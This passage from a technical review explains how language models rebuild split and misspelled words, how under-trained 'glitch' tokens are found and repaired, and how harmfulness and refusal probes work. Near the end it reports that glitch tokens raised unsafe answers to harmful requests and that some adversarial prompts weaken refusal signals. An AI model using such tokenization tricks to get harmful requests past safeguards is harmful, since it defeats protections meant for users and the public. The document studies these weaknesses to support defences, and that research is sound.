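Attention only looks backwards, so the last piece is the first position at which the model can have all of the word, and a rebuilt word should appear there. Canonicity compares the hidden state at that position with the hidden state of the same word as one token. It is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

canonicity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the state at the last piece and b is the state of the single token. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Busigin and Pinter measure after Layer 30, the second-to-last of 32 layers counted from zero, because the final layer reshapes the state to predict the next token.

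Canonicity is useful only if it correlates with the model's behavior. To test this, all two-piece splits were ranked by canonicity, and the model's top choice for the next token after each split word was compared with its top choice after the whole word. The two matched in 78% of cases in the top fifth of splits and 24% in the bottom fifth.

A model can rebuild "advanced" from one split and fail on another. When the word is split as "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", with nearly the same probabilities as after the whole word. When it is split as "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The second split looks more sensible to a human reader because it separates the verb from its ending. "Shown" follows the same pattern. The split "sh" + "own" has a canonicity of 0.96, while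 "show" + "n" has 0.29 and leads to "ights", as in "nights".

A likely reason is that some last pieces identify the word better than others. Few words end in "vanced", so that piece almost identifies the word by itself. Thousands of words begin or end in "d", so the model has to rely on what it carries over from the earlier piece. Busigin and Pinter don't test this explanation. Splits without a single-letter piece can also fail, since "ge" + "nder" fails (0.36) while "g" + "ender" succeeds (0.98). All these splits have two tokens, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of the damage.

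### Pairs of words that separate attention from the MLP

A model could fail to rebuild a split word because attention carried too little information from the first piece, or because the MLP used that information poorly. Busigin and Pinter distinguished these causes by comparing pairs of split words that share one piece, where the model rebuilds one word but not the other.

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split |
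|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (canonicity 0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

"Poor" (po + or) and "error" (err + or) end in the same piece, so the last position starts from the same embedding in both runs. Any difference between the runs at that position must come from "po" or "err", and only attention can carry it there. "Folder" (fo + lder) and "food" (fo + od) share their first piece, and measurements confirmed that attention delivers nearly the same vector in both runs. The difference must then come from how the MLP processes "lder" or "od".

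The researchers applied activation patching to more than 6,000 pairs of each kind, copying one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. In effect, they tested whether a model given "error" would produce a representation of "poor".

For pairs that share the last piece, copying the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. For pairs that share the first piece, copying that output closed 1%, and copying the MLP output of Layer 1 closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the embedding already there. About half of the gap remained, so other layers contribute too.

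Two controls make this more convincing. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. In a similar experiment on ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed 6%, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 attention does carry information between ordinary words, but it matters about eight times as much when the tokens belong to one word. The patch also made the model's top prediction for pairs like "poor" and "error" match the one after the successful word more often, in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%.

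Most of the signal that attention carries passes through three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Their output points only very slightly towards the embedding of the full word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Attention therefore adds a small adjustment that depends on the first piece, rather than the full word, and the MLP builds on it. Without the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

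### How attention finds the matching piece

For this to work, attention at "or" has to pick out "po" and not some other earlier token. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model, without running it on any text. They broke the score that decides how much one token attends to another into six terms. One depends only on which two tokens are involved:

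affinity(i, j) = (eᵢ W eⱼᵀ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the current token, eⱼ that of the earlier one, W is a matrix of learned weights, and the two σ values normalise for size. Because no text is needed, the researchers could compute a token's affinity with all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one head of the first layer, "iens" had the highest affinity with "sap" and "Al", forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". In the same head, "Jackson" had high affinity with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The mechanism therefore joins names as well as pieces of a single word, and generally favours pairs that are frequent in web text.

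Two other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. Attention therefore goes to earlier tokens that are close to the current token and often occur with it. A misspelling can produce neighbouring tokens that rarely occur together, so attention would depend mostly on closeness. This follows from the formula, but Kamoda and colleagues did not test it on misspelled words. They also note that their analysis covers only part of the process, because it doesn't explain how the model avoids merging a complete word with the word before it.

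### Longer words and other models

A word split into six pieces takes more layers to rebuild than a word split into two. Busigin and Pinter measured how many by copying the entire hidden state at the last piece from a successful run into a failed one, layer by layer. They recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap between the two runs. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words reached that point by Layer 2 and six-piece words by Layer 6, the seventh of 32 layers. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

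The middle pieces of a word relay some of the information from the first piece to the last, each passing it on within a window of two or three layers. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-piece word lowered canonicity at the last piece by 21%, compared with 9% for three-piece words, which have only one middle position.

The same division between attention and the MLP appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families. The depth at which they rebuilt words varied with how they represent word order. Six models, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2, use rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the relative distance between two tokens directly. These models rebuilt two-piece words by Layers 1 to 3. Five others, including GPT-2, use learned absolute positions, which give each position its own vector, and they needed 5 to 10 layers. In the two larger GPT-2 models, the state at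 the last piece after Layer 1 closed only 2% of the gap, so the first-layer attention examined in the weight analysis can be no more than the start of the process there.

This early finish is encouraging for safety, because if the model has rebuilt a word by Layer 6, the other 25 layers can work with almost the same representation as usual. But the harmfulness signal also forms early, so a word that takes longer to rebuild might contribute less to it. A refusal signal that disappears only in the late layers would need a different explanation.

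### Predicting a failure before the model answers

If the early layers determine whether the model rebuilds a split word, the outcome should be detectable in their hidden states. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to detect it at Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. They averaged the hidden states of split words the model rebuilt, did the same for those it failed to rebuild, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. A new word's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

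The probe's accuracy is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.94 on words without context and 0.97 on words inside Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. With shuffled labels, AUROC fell to chance.

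However, these figures come from the clearest cases. The researchers counted the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity as successes and the fifth with the lowest as failures, and left out the 60% in between. The probe would do worse on a realistic mix of splits. Across the twelve models, the score for isolated words ranged from 0.76 to 0.94.

Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag tokenization failures while the model is running. A developer could in principle apply it to the words of a request before the model answers, but would first need to test it on misspelled words, which the study does not include.

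### When every letter is a token

Artificially splitting a word in two is a mild form of fragmentation. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case, in which each letter of a correctly spelled question is its own token. At every layer and position, they listed the five tokens whose input embeddings were closest to the hidden state. They counted a token from the question's normal tokenization as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists.

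| Model | Normal tokens recovered at the best layer | Loss of accuracy with single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 30.8–35.8 points |

The ranges cover four question-answering benchmarks. Two interventions tested whether the models need the recovered words. In the first, the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that points towards a word's normal token, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started in the early layers but barely changed when they started in the late ones. In the second, they stopped the letters of a word from attending to one another. This also did the most damage in the early layers, and blocking this attention in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words. The results agree with the patching experiments on where rebuilding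 happens, and also show that ordinary question answering depends on it.

Recovery does not fully measure understanding, though. The Qwen model recovered only about half of the tokens but lost little accuracy, while the much smaller Llama model recovered more and lost over 30 points. Qwen may represent some words in a form that a comparison with embeddings misses, or it may be able to answer many questions without those words. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that canonicity has the same limitation, because a state that differs from the usual one could still carry the meaning. Low canonicity can therefore indicate that a word has been lost, but it does not prove it.

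### Does the model look words up or compose them?

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model has an "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. In their account, attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token, and the MLPs then retrieve the stored word. If so, a misspelled word would either retrieve the right entry or fail to. If the model instead composes words by a continuous calculation, a misspelling could also produce a representation that is only partly right.

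Their first evidence for retrieval comes from a probe trained on Llama 2 7B to distinguish real words from nonsense words, which they made by shuffling the pieces of real words. At the best layer, the probe was right 89% of the time. They also split ordinary words, put 100 tokens of normal text before each one, and checked which embedding in the vocabulary was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. Leaving out the context lowered the rate only slightly.

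Layer 15 is far later than Layer 2, but the two studies measured different things. Patching shows when the hidden state contains enough information for later layers to finish rebuilding the word, while comparing the state with embeddings shows when it resembles the word's own embedding. The first can happen at an earlier layer than the second.

The strongest evidence for the inner lexicon comes from switching off MLP outputs. Kaplan and colleagues took words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", and found the few MLP outputs that already resembled the whole word. When they removed these outputs, in about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. Removals also made the model worse at naming the capital of a country whose name was split into two pieces. Its accuracy fell from 88% to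 74% with random removals, and to 41% when the researchers removed the outputs that carried the country's name.

Busigin and Pinter argue against strict retrieval, in which the Layer 1 MLP fetches a stored entry for the word. They multiplied the MLP's output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined, with no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared. This result does not rule out strict retrieval. If the MLP retrieved one fixed vector, adding half of it would still move the hidden state about half as far, so the curve would be smooth under both accounts. A better test would change the MLP's input gradually and check whether the output switches abruptly from one word to another.

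Other experiments suggest that models differ in how they combine word pieces. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, passed the two halves of each of 3,432 words separately through six models, added the resulting vectors, and checked whether the sum, after a fixed rotation, was closest to the vector of the whole word. This worked well at most layers in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In two Llama 3 models, it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all after that, unless both halves had gone through the model together. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama may rely more on memorized combinations. Addition also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words like "limit".

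The two accounts may be more similar than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because a word can come from several vectors added together and from more than one layer, which is hard to distinguish from composition with learned components. The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which the weights store information about particular words and common pairs, and the layers combine it gradually. If so, partly rebuilt words should be common, as the wide spread of canonicity values also suggests.

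### Misspelled words

When a word is misspelled, the model has to correct it as well as join its pieces. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by swapping, deleting or inserting one character in words that normally have their own token. At the best layer, the hidden state in Llama 2 7B matched the intended word in about 40% of cases, half the rate for correctly spelled words that had been split. The hidden state matched at one or more layers for 66% of the misspelled words and 93% of the correctly spelled ones. Success on correctly spelled words is therefore a poor guide to success on typos, even though matches peak at similar depths for both.

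Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tried to find the parts of the network that do the repairing. Their models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". Each definition came in three forms: clean, with a typo ("youneg"), and correctly spelled but split into as many tokens as the typo version ("y" + "oung"). A neuron, meaning one unit inside an MLP, got the score

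Δ = activity with typo − the larger of (activity when clean, activity when split)

Subtracting the split version keeps the score from also picking out neurons that respond to any fragmented word. The "typo neurons" are the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores.

In every family, many of these neurons were in the middle layers, where models combine information from the whole sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also had many in the late ones. Repairing a misspelling thus seems to involve more of the network than joining the pieces of a correct word, which is plausible because the surrounding sentence often reveals the intended word. The team then switched off the typo neurons in Gemma 2 and compared the effect with that of switching off an equal number of random neurons.

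| Model and input | Intact | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B, one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B, clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, one typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B, clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B, one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Performance fell about as much on clean text as on misspelled text. The neurons evidently do something useful, but the name "typo neurons" is too specific, and Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they also handle general grammar or word structure. The method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts, since both would be more active.

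The attention heads that reacted most to typos ("typo heads") spread their attention more widely over the sentence. But in the 27B model, switching off these heads left accuracy on misspelled text at 67%, while switching off random heads reduced it to 33%. Larger models therefore probably don't depend on a few specialised heads to repair misspelled words.

### How a disturbance spreads through the layers

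One damaged word can also affect the hidden states of the text after it. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced six kinds of disturbance (random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens) through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. When 5% of the characters were mistyped, the smallest GPT-2's continuation differed from the original by 51%, measured in edits. The difference was 21% when 5% of the words were replaced at random and 13% when they were replaced with synonyms.

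A 5% chance of a typo per letter affects about 23% of five-letter words, so these rates are not equivalent. A changed continuation also doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood, because a model can continue the same text in many ways.

The researchers compared GPT-2's hidden states for clean and disturbed text using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two sets of vectors are in their overall arrangement. Random characters and typos gave the lowest similarity, while shuffled tokens left it comparatively high. Part of the low similarity comes from misalignment. A typo usually adds tokens, which pushes everything after it to a later position, so the comparison matches the state of one word with the state of another. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from these results that broken words disturb the network more than broken word order does.

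They also estimated the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary, which doesn't require matching positions. At higher noise rates, typos and random characters lowered this number in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it, so broken spelling and wrong words affect these layers differently. The early layers of the Qwen models responded differently to typos, and it is unclear what a rise or fall in this number means for comprehension.

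Activation patching could show which of these changes matter, but it requires the two runs to line up token by token. The team therefore patched only the runs with random or shuffled tokens. For typos, they measured how the hidden states change but did not identify a cause.

### Words that never had a token of their own

Measuring canonicity requires a single-token version of the word as a reference, so Busigin and Pinter could study only common words. Tokenizers normally split rare words, names and technical terms into several pieces, even when the user spells them correctly. These words often determine whether a request is dangerous.

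Kaplan and colleagues tested such words by inserting the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B repeated 64% of the words from the best single layer and 77.4% from at least one layer. They take the remaining 22.6% as a sign that the inner lexicon has gaps, though a model might also represent a word's meaning without being able to reproduce the word from one vector.

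Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used the same technique to watch longer words form. When the name "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", "Lay" appeared at the second piece in the first layer, then "Layla" at the last piece in the fifth. They found this step-by-step merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati. The merging resembles the relays in artificially split words, which suggests that the two kinds of word share a mechanism. Tokenizers split text much more in some languages than in others. Qwen3's tokenizer, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English.

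Some newer models look up common phrases in a table instead of relying only on early layers to rebuild them. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) from DeepSeek argue that models waste early layers on rebuilding familiar names and phrases that a table could supply. Their module, Engram, uses the last few tokens as a key to fetch a stored vector and adds it to the hidden state. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a reasoning test, than a model without it that had the same size and used the same compute. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar lookup. The layer counts from Llama 2 may not apply to these models.

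Engram retrieves vectors from a table keyed by token sequences, so a misspelling retrieves the vector for a different sequence. A gate compares the retrieved vector with the current hidden state and shrinks its contribution when the two don't match. But the gate can't supply the correct vector, so the ordinary layers would still have to rebuild the misspelled word.

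## Glitch tokens: what happens when a token has barely been trained

In the experiments on split words, the pieces mostly had usable embeddings, and the difficulty was in joining them. But a vocabulary also contains tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training text. Researchers call them glitch tokens, because a model that receives one may fail to repeat it or may answer about something unrelated.

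### Discovery and cause

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident. They were clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up, though they had nothing to do with the clusters. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

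They then asked the models to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and 374 caused problems. About 133 of these were "truly weird": the models stalled, evaded the request, produced an unrelated word or insulted the user. The other 241 were "merely confused". ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". The same tendency to produce the usual word probably helps a model read typing errors.

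Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the cause was a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. If the tokenizer's text includes forum threads, game logs and the code of online shops, a username or label that recurs there can get its own token. If the developers then leave those pages out of the model's training text, the model never learns how to use the token.

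*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides good evidence for this. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and only 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens proved to be severely under-trained. OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178. In StarCoder2, a family of programming models, several such tokens came from a single document that repeated a long placeholder string.

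BPE also produces under-trained tokens without any mismatch, because it keeps every intermediate piece. In the toy tokenizer from the first section, "lo" has its own number, but in the four training words it always merges with "w" into "low". A model trained on those words would never receive "lo" by itself. The misspelling "loew" would produce it, because only l and o merge, leaving [lo, e, w]. Similarly, GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it was a step towards " TheNitromeFan". A typing error can therefore split a familiar word into pieces that include one the model has hardly seen. The rare token "sembly", from the misspelling of "assembly", looks like such a case.

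### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo search for these tokens without the training text, because a lack of training leaves traces in the model's weights. A model has a table of input embeddings and an output table. The output table has one vector per token and turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. Some models use a single table for both.

In models with separate input and output embedding tables, an unusually short input embedding can be a sign that a token has barely been trained. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly during training. The input embedding of a token that never appears therefore stays small or shrinks towards zero.

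The output table behaves differently, because every training step lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never come next receive nearly the same push each time, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens they know to be unused, then measure each token's distance from this average as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average and the token's output vector. A distance near zero suggests that the token has barely been trained. They use this measure for models with a single table.

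They then checked the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also compare their measures with actual token counts, and the two agreed closely. Prompting with nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone, so the shortcut misses few. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

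A token's position relative to the other embeddings is a less dependable sign. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that the glitch tokens lay closest to the centre of all embeddings in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2. They suspect that these tokens' embeddings had barely moved from their starting values, which differ between models.

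New tokenizers have replaced the old glitch tokens with new ones. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens on their list, and that GPT-4o, which has a different tokenizer, has its own glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek's models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Users have since reported glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

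### Why the counts differ so widely

Li, Liu and colleagues made the first systematic catalogue of glitch tokens in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. A token that failed any of these tasks counted as a glitch token, which gave 7,895 out of 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies. The researchers sorted the tokens into five types. They also sorted the models' reactions into five types, and the most common were spelling mistakes and random characters. In one example, an older OpenAI model properly answered a question about the game studio "Nitrome", but wrote about curry when a missing space before the name produced the token "TheNitrome".

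Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat every token in its vocabulary and counted 6,425 failures out of 32,000. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B. The counts differ mostly because the studies define the problem differently. A model can fail to repeat a token once for many reasons. For example, it fails on a fragment like "bsite" because it completes the fragment instead of copying it. So most tokens that the behavioural studies count as glitches are probably not severely under-trained.

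Zhang and colleagues also found that MLP activity was more scattered for glitch tokens than for normal ones in Llama 2 and two other models. Attention weights were also more scattered in Llama 2, but in the other two models they clustered at higher values than for normal tokens. In Llama 2, both differences were largest in the later layers, roughly 19 to 31, and the researchers infer that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network. With split words, by contrast, a probe could already detect at Layer 2 that the model had failed to rebuild the word. However, the late layers also prepare the answer, so part of the difference there may only reflect that the model is about to give a different answer.

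By 2026, detection relied less on the weights of particular models. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token, and reports better accuracy with fewer queries than earlier methods on ten models. Some researchers now count a token as a glitch only if it fails under each of several differently worded prompts, which removes failures that depend on the wording.

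### Repairing a token from outside the model

Most repair methods change something inside the network. GlitchProber pushes abnormal MLP activity back towards its normal range while the model runs. GlitchEdit, introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), mixes the embeddings of normal tokens into the faulty one. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small trained branches that switch on only for certain inputs. Companies often avoid making such changes to a finished model because they then have to test it again.

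*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) changes the token numbers the model receives, without changing the model itself. If "fortawesome" is a faulty token, the same letters can be encoded as several normal tokens instead. In the paper's example, a model given the single token described a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome" as two words, or the repaired token sequence, it correctly described a library of icons.

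One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, using the repeating, spelling and counting tasks to identify faulty tokens. Deletion repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen. But it also broke 9.7% of the working tokens in Llama and 6.5% in Qwen, so both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Working tokens can break because the tokenizer builds some of them from faulty ones. For example, it builds "infrastructure" from the faulty "rastructure". Without that step, the tokenizer split the word into three pieces, and Qwen failed the tests on it.

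GlitchPatch therefore leaves the tokenizer's rules in place and prepares a separate replacement for each faulty token. It first lists the ways to spell the token's text with tokens that passed all three tasks, including pieces that the tokenizer's own merges would never produce there. A quick score ranks these sequences by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail a few extra tests. The eight best go on to a fuller evaluation with twelve test prompts, where each receives the score

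U = (repaired / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8)

Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 tests with the original token. A two-piece replacement, which adds one token, fixes 7 of the 8 failures but breaks 1 of the 4 successes. Its score is 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.0025, or about 0.08, which is above the minimum of 0.05. If it had broken two successes, the score would have been negative. A candidate must also pass three compulsory checks, and the selected candidate must pass four more tests on prompts not used in the selection. Otherwise the original token stays.

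When a user sends a request, the tokenizer works as usual. The program then looks up each token number in the finished table and swaps in any replacement listed there. The text stays the same, and a request without a listed token reaches the model unchanged.

On ten models, the method repaired an average of 85% of the glitch tokens, and the share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. The rival methods did worse in this comparison than in their own papers.

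| Method | What it changes | Repair rate in its own paper | Repair rate measured by Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | MLP activity | 50.1% | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | – | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches | 86.9% | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs, and using it increased the average delay per request by less than 0.1%. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model, even by fine-tuning. Some glitch tokens can't be repaired because no sequence of normal tokens spells the same text. These made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

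Repair rates on such tests overstate the practical benefit. In a separate trial, five models had to answer questions about a named thing, copy a sentence and complete code, with a glitch token in each task. GlitchPatch raised their average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. On ordinary benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch made a replacement in 489 questions and changed the result for seven, five of them for the better.

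### A poor embedding and an unfamiliar combination

A glitch token and a fragmented word can both keep a model from recognizing a word, but for different reasons. When "Fortawesome" is one token, the model gets a single vector for it. If training has barely changed that vector, it encodes neither the letters nor the meaning, and later layers can only infer the word from the rest of the sentence. When "biscuit" is split into "b", "isc" and "uit", each piece may have a well-trained embedding, but the early layers have to combine them to recover the word (detokenization).

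Splitting a word into smaller tokens can help when the word's own token has barely been trained. With "fortawesome", it replaces a nearly empty vector with several useful ones, which the early layers can often combine. Splitting "Infrastructure" does harm because the model already had a good embedding for the whole word and now has to rebuild it from an unfamiliar sequence.

Other results from Tang and colleagues suggest that the combination of pieces matters as well as the pieces themselves. GlitchPatch uses only pieces that pass all three tasks individually, yet its repair rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 81.7% when the researchers removed the part of the quick score that tests neighbouring pairs. Two tokens that work on their own can evidently make a poor pair, as "advance" and "d" did in Llama 2. Limiting the choice to the tokenizer's own merge history lowered the rate further,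 to 73.8%.

Smaller tokens make letters easier to count, as Zheng and colleagues found with single-character tokens, but this explains at most part of the gain from splitting glitch tokens. Two of the three tasks are about letters, so a split might turn a failure into a pass even though the original embedding was sound. If this were the main reason for the repairs, splitting each glitch token into single characters or bytes should work best. In three models, that repaired only 48 to 54%, compared with 85 to 89% for GlitchPatch. When Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that a model could not repeat, GlitchPatch still repaired 82%.

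### Glitch tokens in harmful requests

The wrong answer about "fortawesome" was fluent, and the user could not have told from it that the model had misread the question. If a glitch token stood for the word that made a request dangerous, the model might likewise assess a different request from the one the user made. Common words for dangerous things are unlikely to be glitch tokens, since they occur often in ordinary text. Rare names and the leftover pieces of misspelled words are more plausible.

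Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could weaken a model's safeguards, but they did not measure this. Tang and colleagues tested three models, which gave unsafe answers to an average of 23.4% of harmful requests containing a glitch token, and to 6.1% with GlitchPatch switched on. The text of the requests was the same in both conditions, so the change in tokenization must have caused the difference. The overall effect of the glitch tokens is less clear, because Tang and colleagues do not report how the models answered the same requests without glitch tokens.

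Tang and colleagues also tested the same three models on harmless prompts, placing glitch tokens in ordinary sentences and asking about the normal words around them. The models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly without any repair and 89.3% with GlitchPatch, so the glitch tokens barely affected how the models processed the surrounding words. If the same is true of harmful requests, the models processed most of the request correctly, and the failure came later, in the harmfulness signal or in the step from that signal to a refusal. This inference is loose because the two experiments used different prompts and the harmless one included only tokens that at least one method could repair.

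GlitchEdit repaired fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but left fewer unsafe answers (8.8% against 15.6%), which also suggests that reading a token and responding safely to it are partly separate. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to GlitchEdit's design, which targets unsafe behaviour directly. However, they judged only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether the models misread the token or read it correctly and still responded unsafely. Researchers could find out by applying a probe to the hidden states of the same request before and after the replacement.

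## Probes: whether the harmfulness signal survives fragmentation

Probes can help show whether a model that answers a fragmented harmful request failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Most evidence on harmfulness probes comes from normally spelled requests, so it is only indirect evidence about fragmentation.

### Computing a harmfulness direction

The simplest harmfulness probe compares two averages. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position for each prompt, and average the states within each set. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

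v = (mean harmful state − mean harmless state) / |mean harmful state − mean harmless state|

*HARC* uses 300 prompts of each kind. Every layer and token position has its own direction.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have the states (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two harmless prompts have the states (0, 1) and (−2, 3), which average (−1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so v is (1, 0). The second number varies from prompt to prompt, but it averages 2 in both sets, so it cancels in the difference.

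A new prompt's score is the dot product h · v, the projection of its state h onto the direction v. A prompt with state (2, 5) scores 2. The harmful prompts average 3 and the harmless ones −1, so with a threshold halfway between them, at 1, the probe classifies this prompt as harmful.

Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding the direction to a hidden state while the model is running and seeing how the answer changes. This tests whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, which a score alone cannot show.

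### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused also follow the clustering pattern described earlier. They lie near the other harmless requests at the last instruction token, but near the refused harmful requests at the last prompt token.

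Steering a harmless instruction along either direction makes the model refuse it, so we can't tell from refusals alone what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore steered the model during their reply inversion task, which asks whether the request could cause harm and has the model answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The table shows the typical effect of steering.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
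|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement both ways. The refusal direction produces "No" even for the harmful request, where that answer is wrong, so it evidently pushes the model towards words of refusal without making the request seem more dangerous. Its "No" for the harmless request is weaker evidence, because the model would have given that answer anyway. The most persuasive result is that the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly" for the cake request, since a general tendency to refuse would have produced "No".

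The harmfulness signal was also more stable than the refusal signal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed, and some adversarial prompts weakened the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. If fragmentation worked the same way, a model that understood a fragmented harmful request would usually still represent it as harmful, whether or not it refused. But the experiments did not include fragmented requests.

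### Inputs that suppress the harmfulness signal

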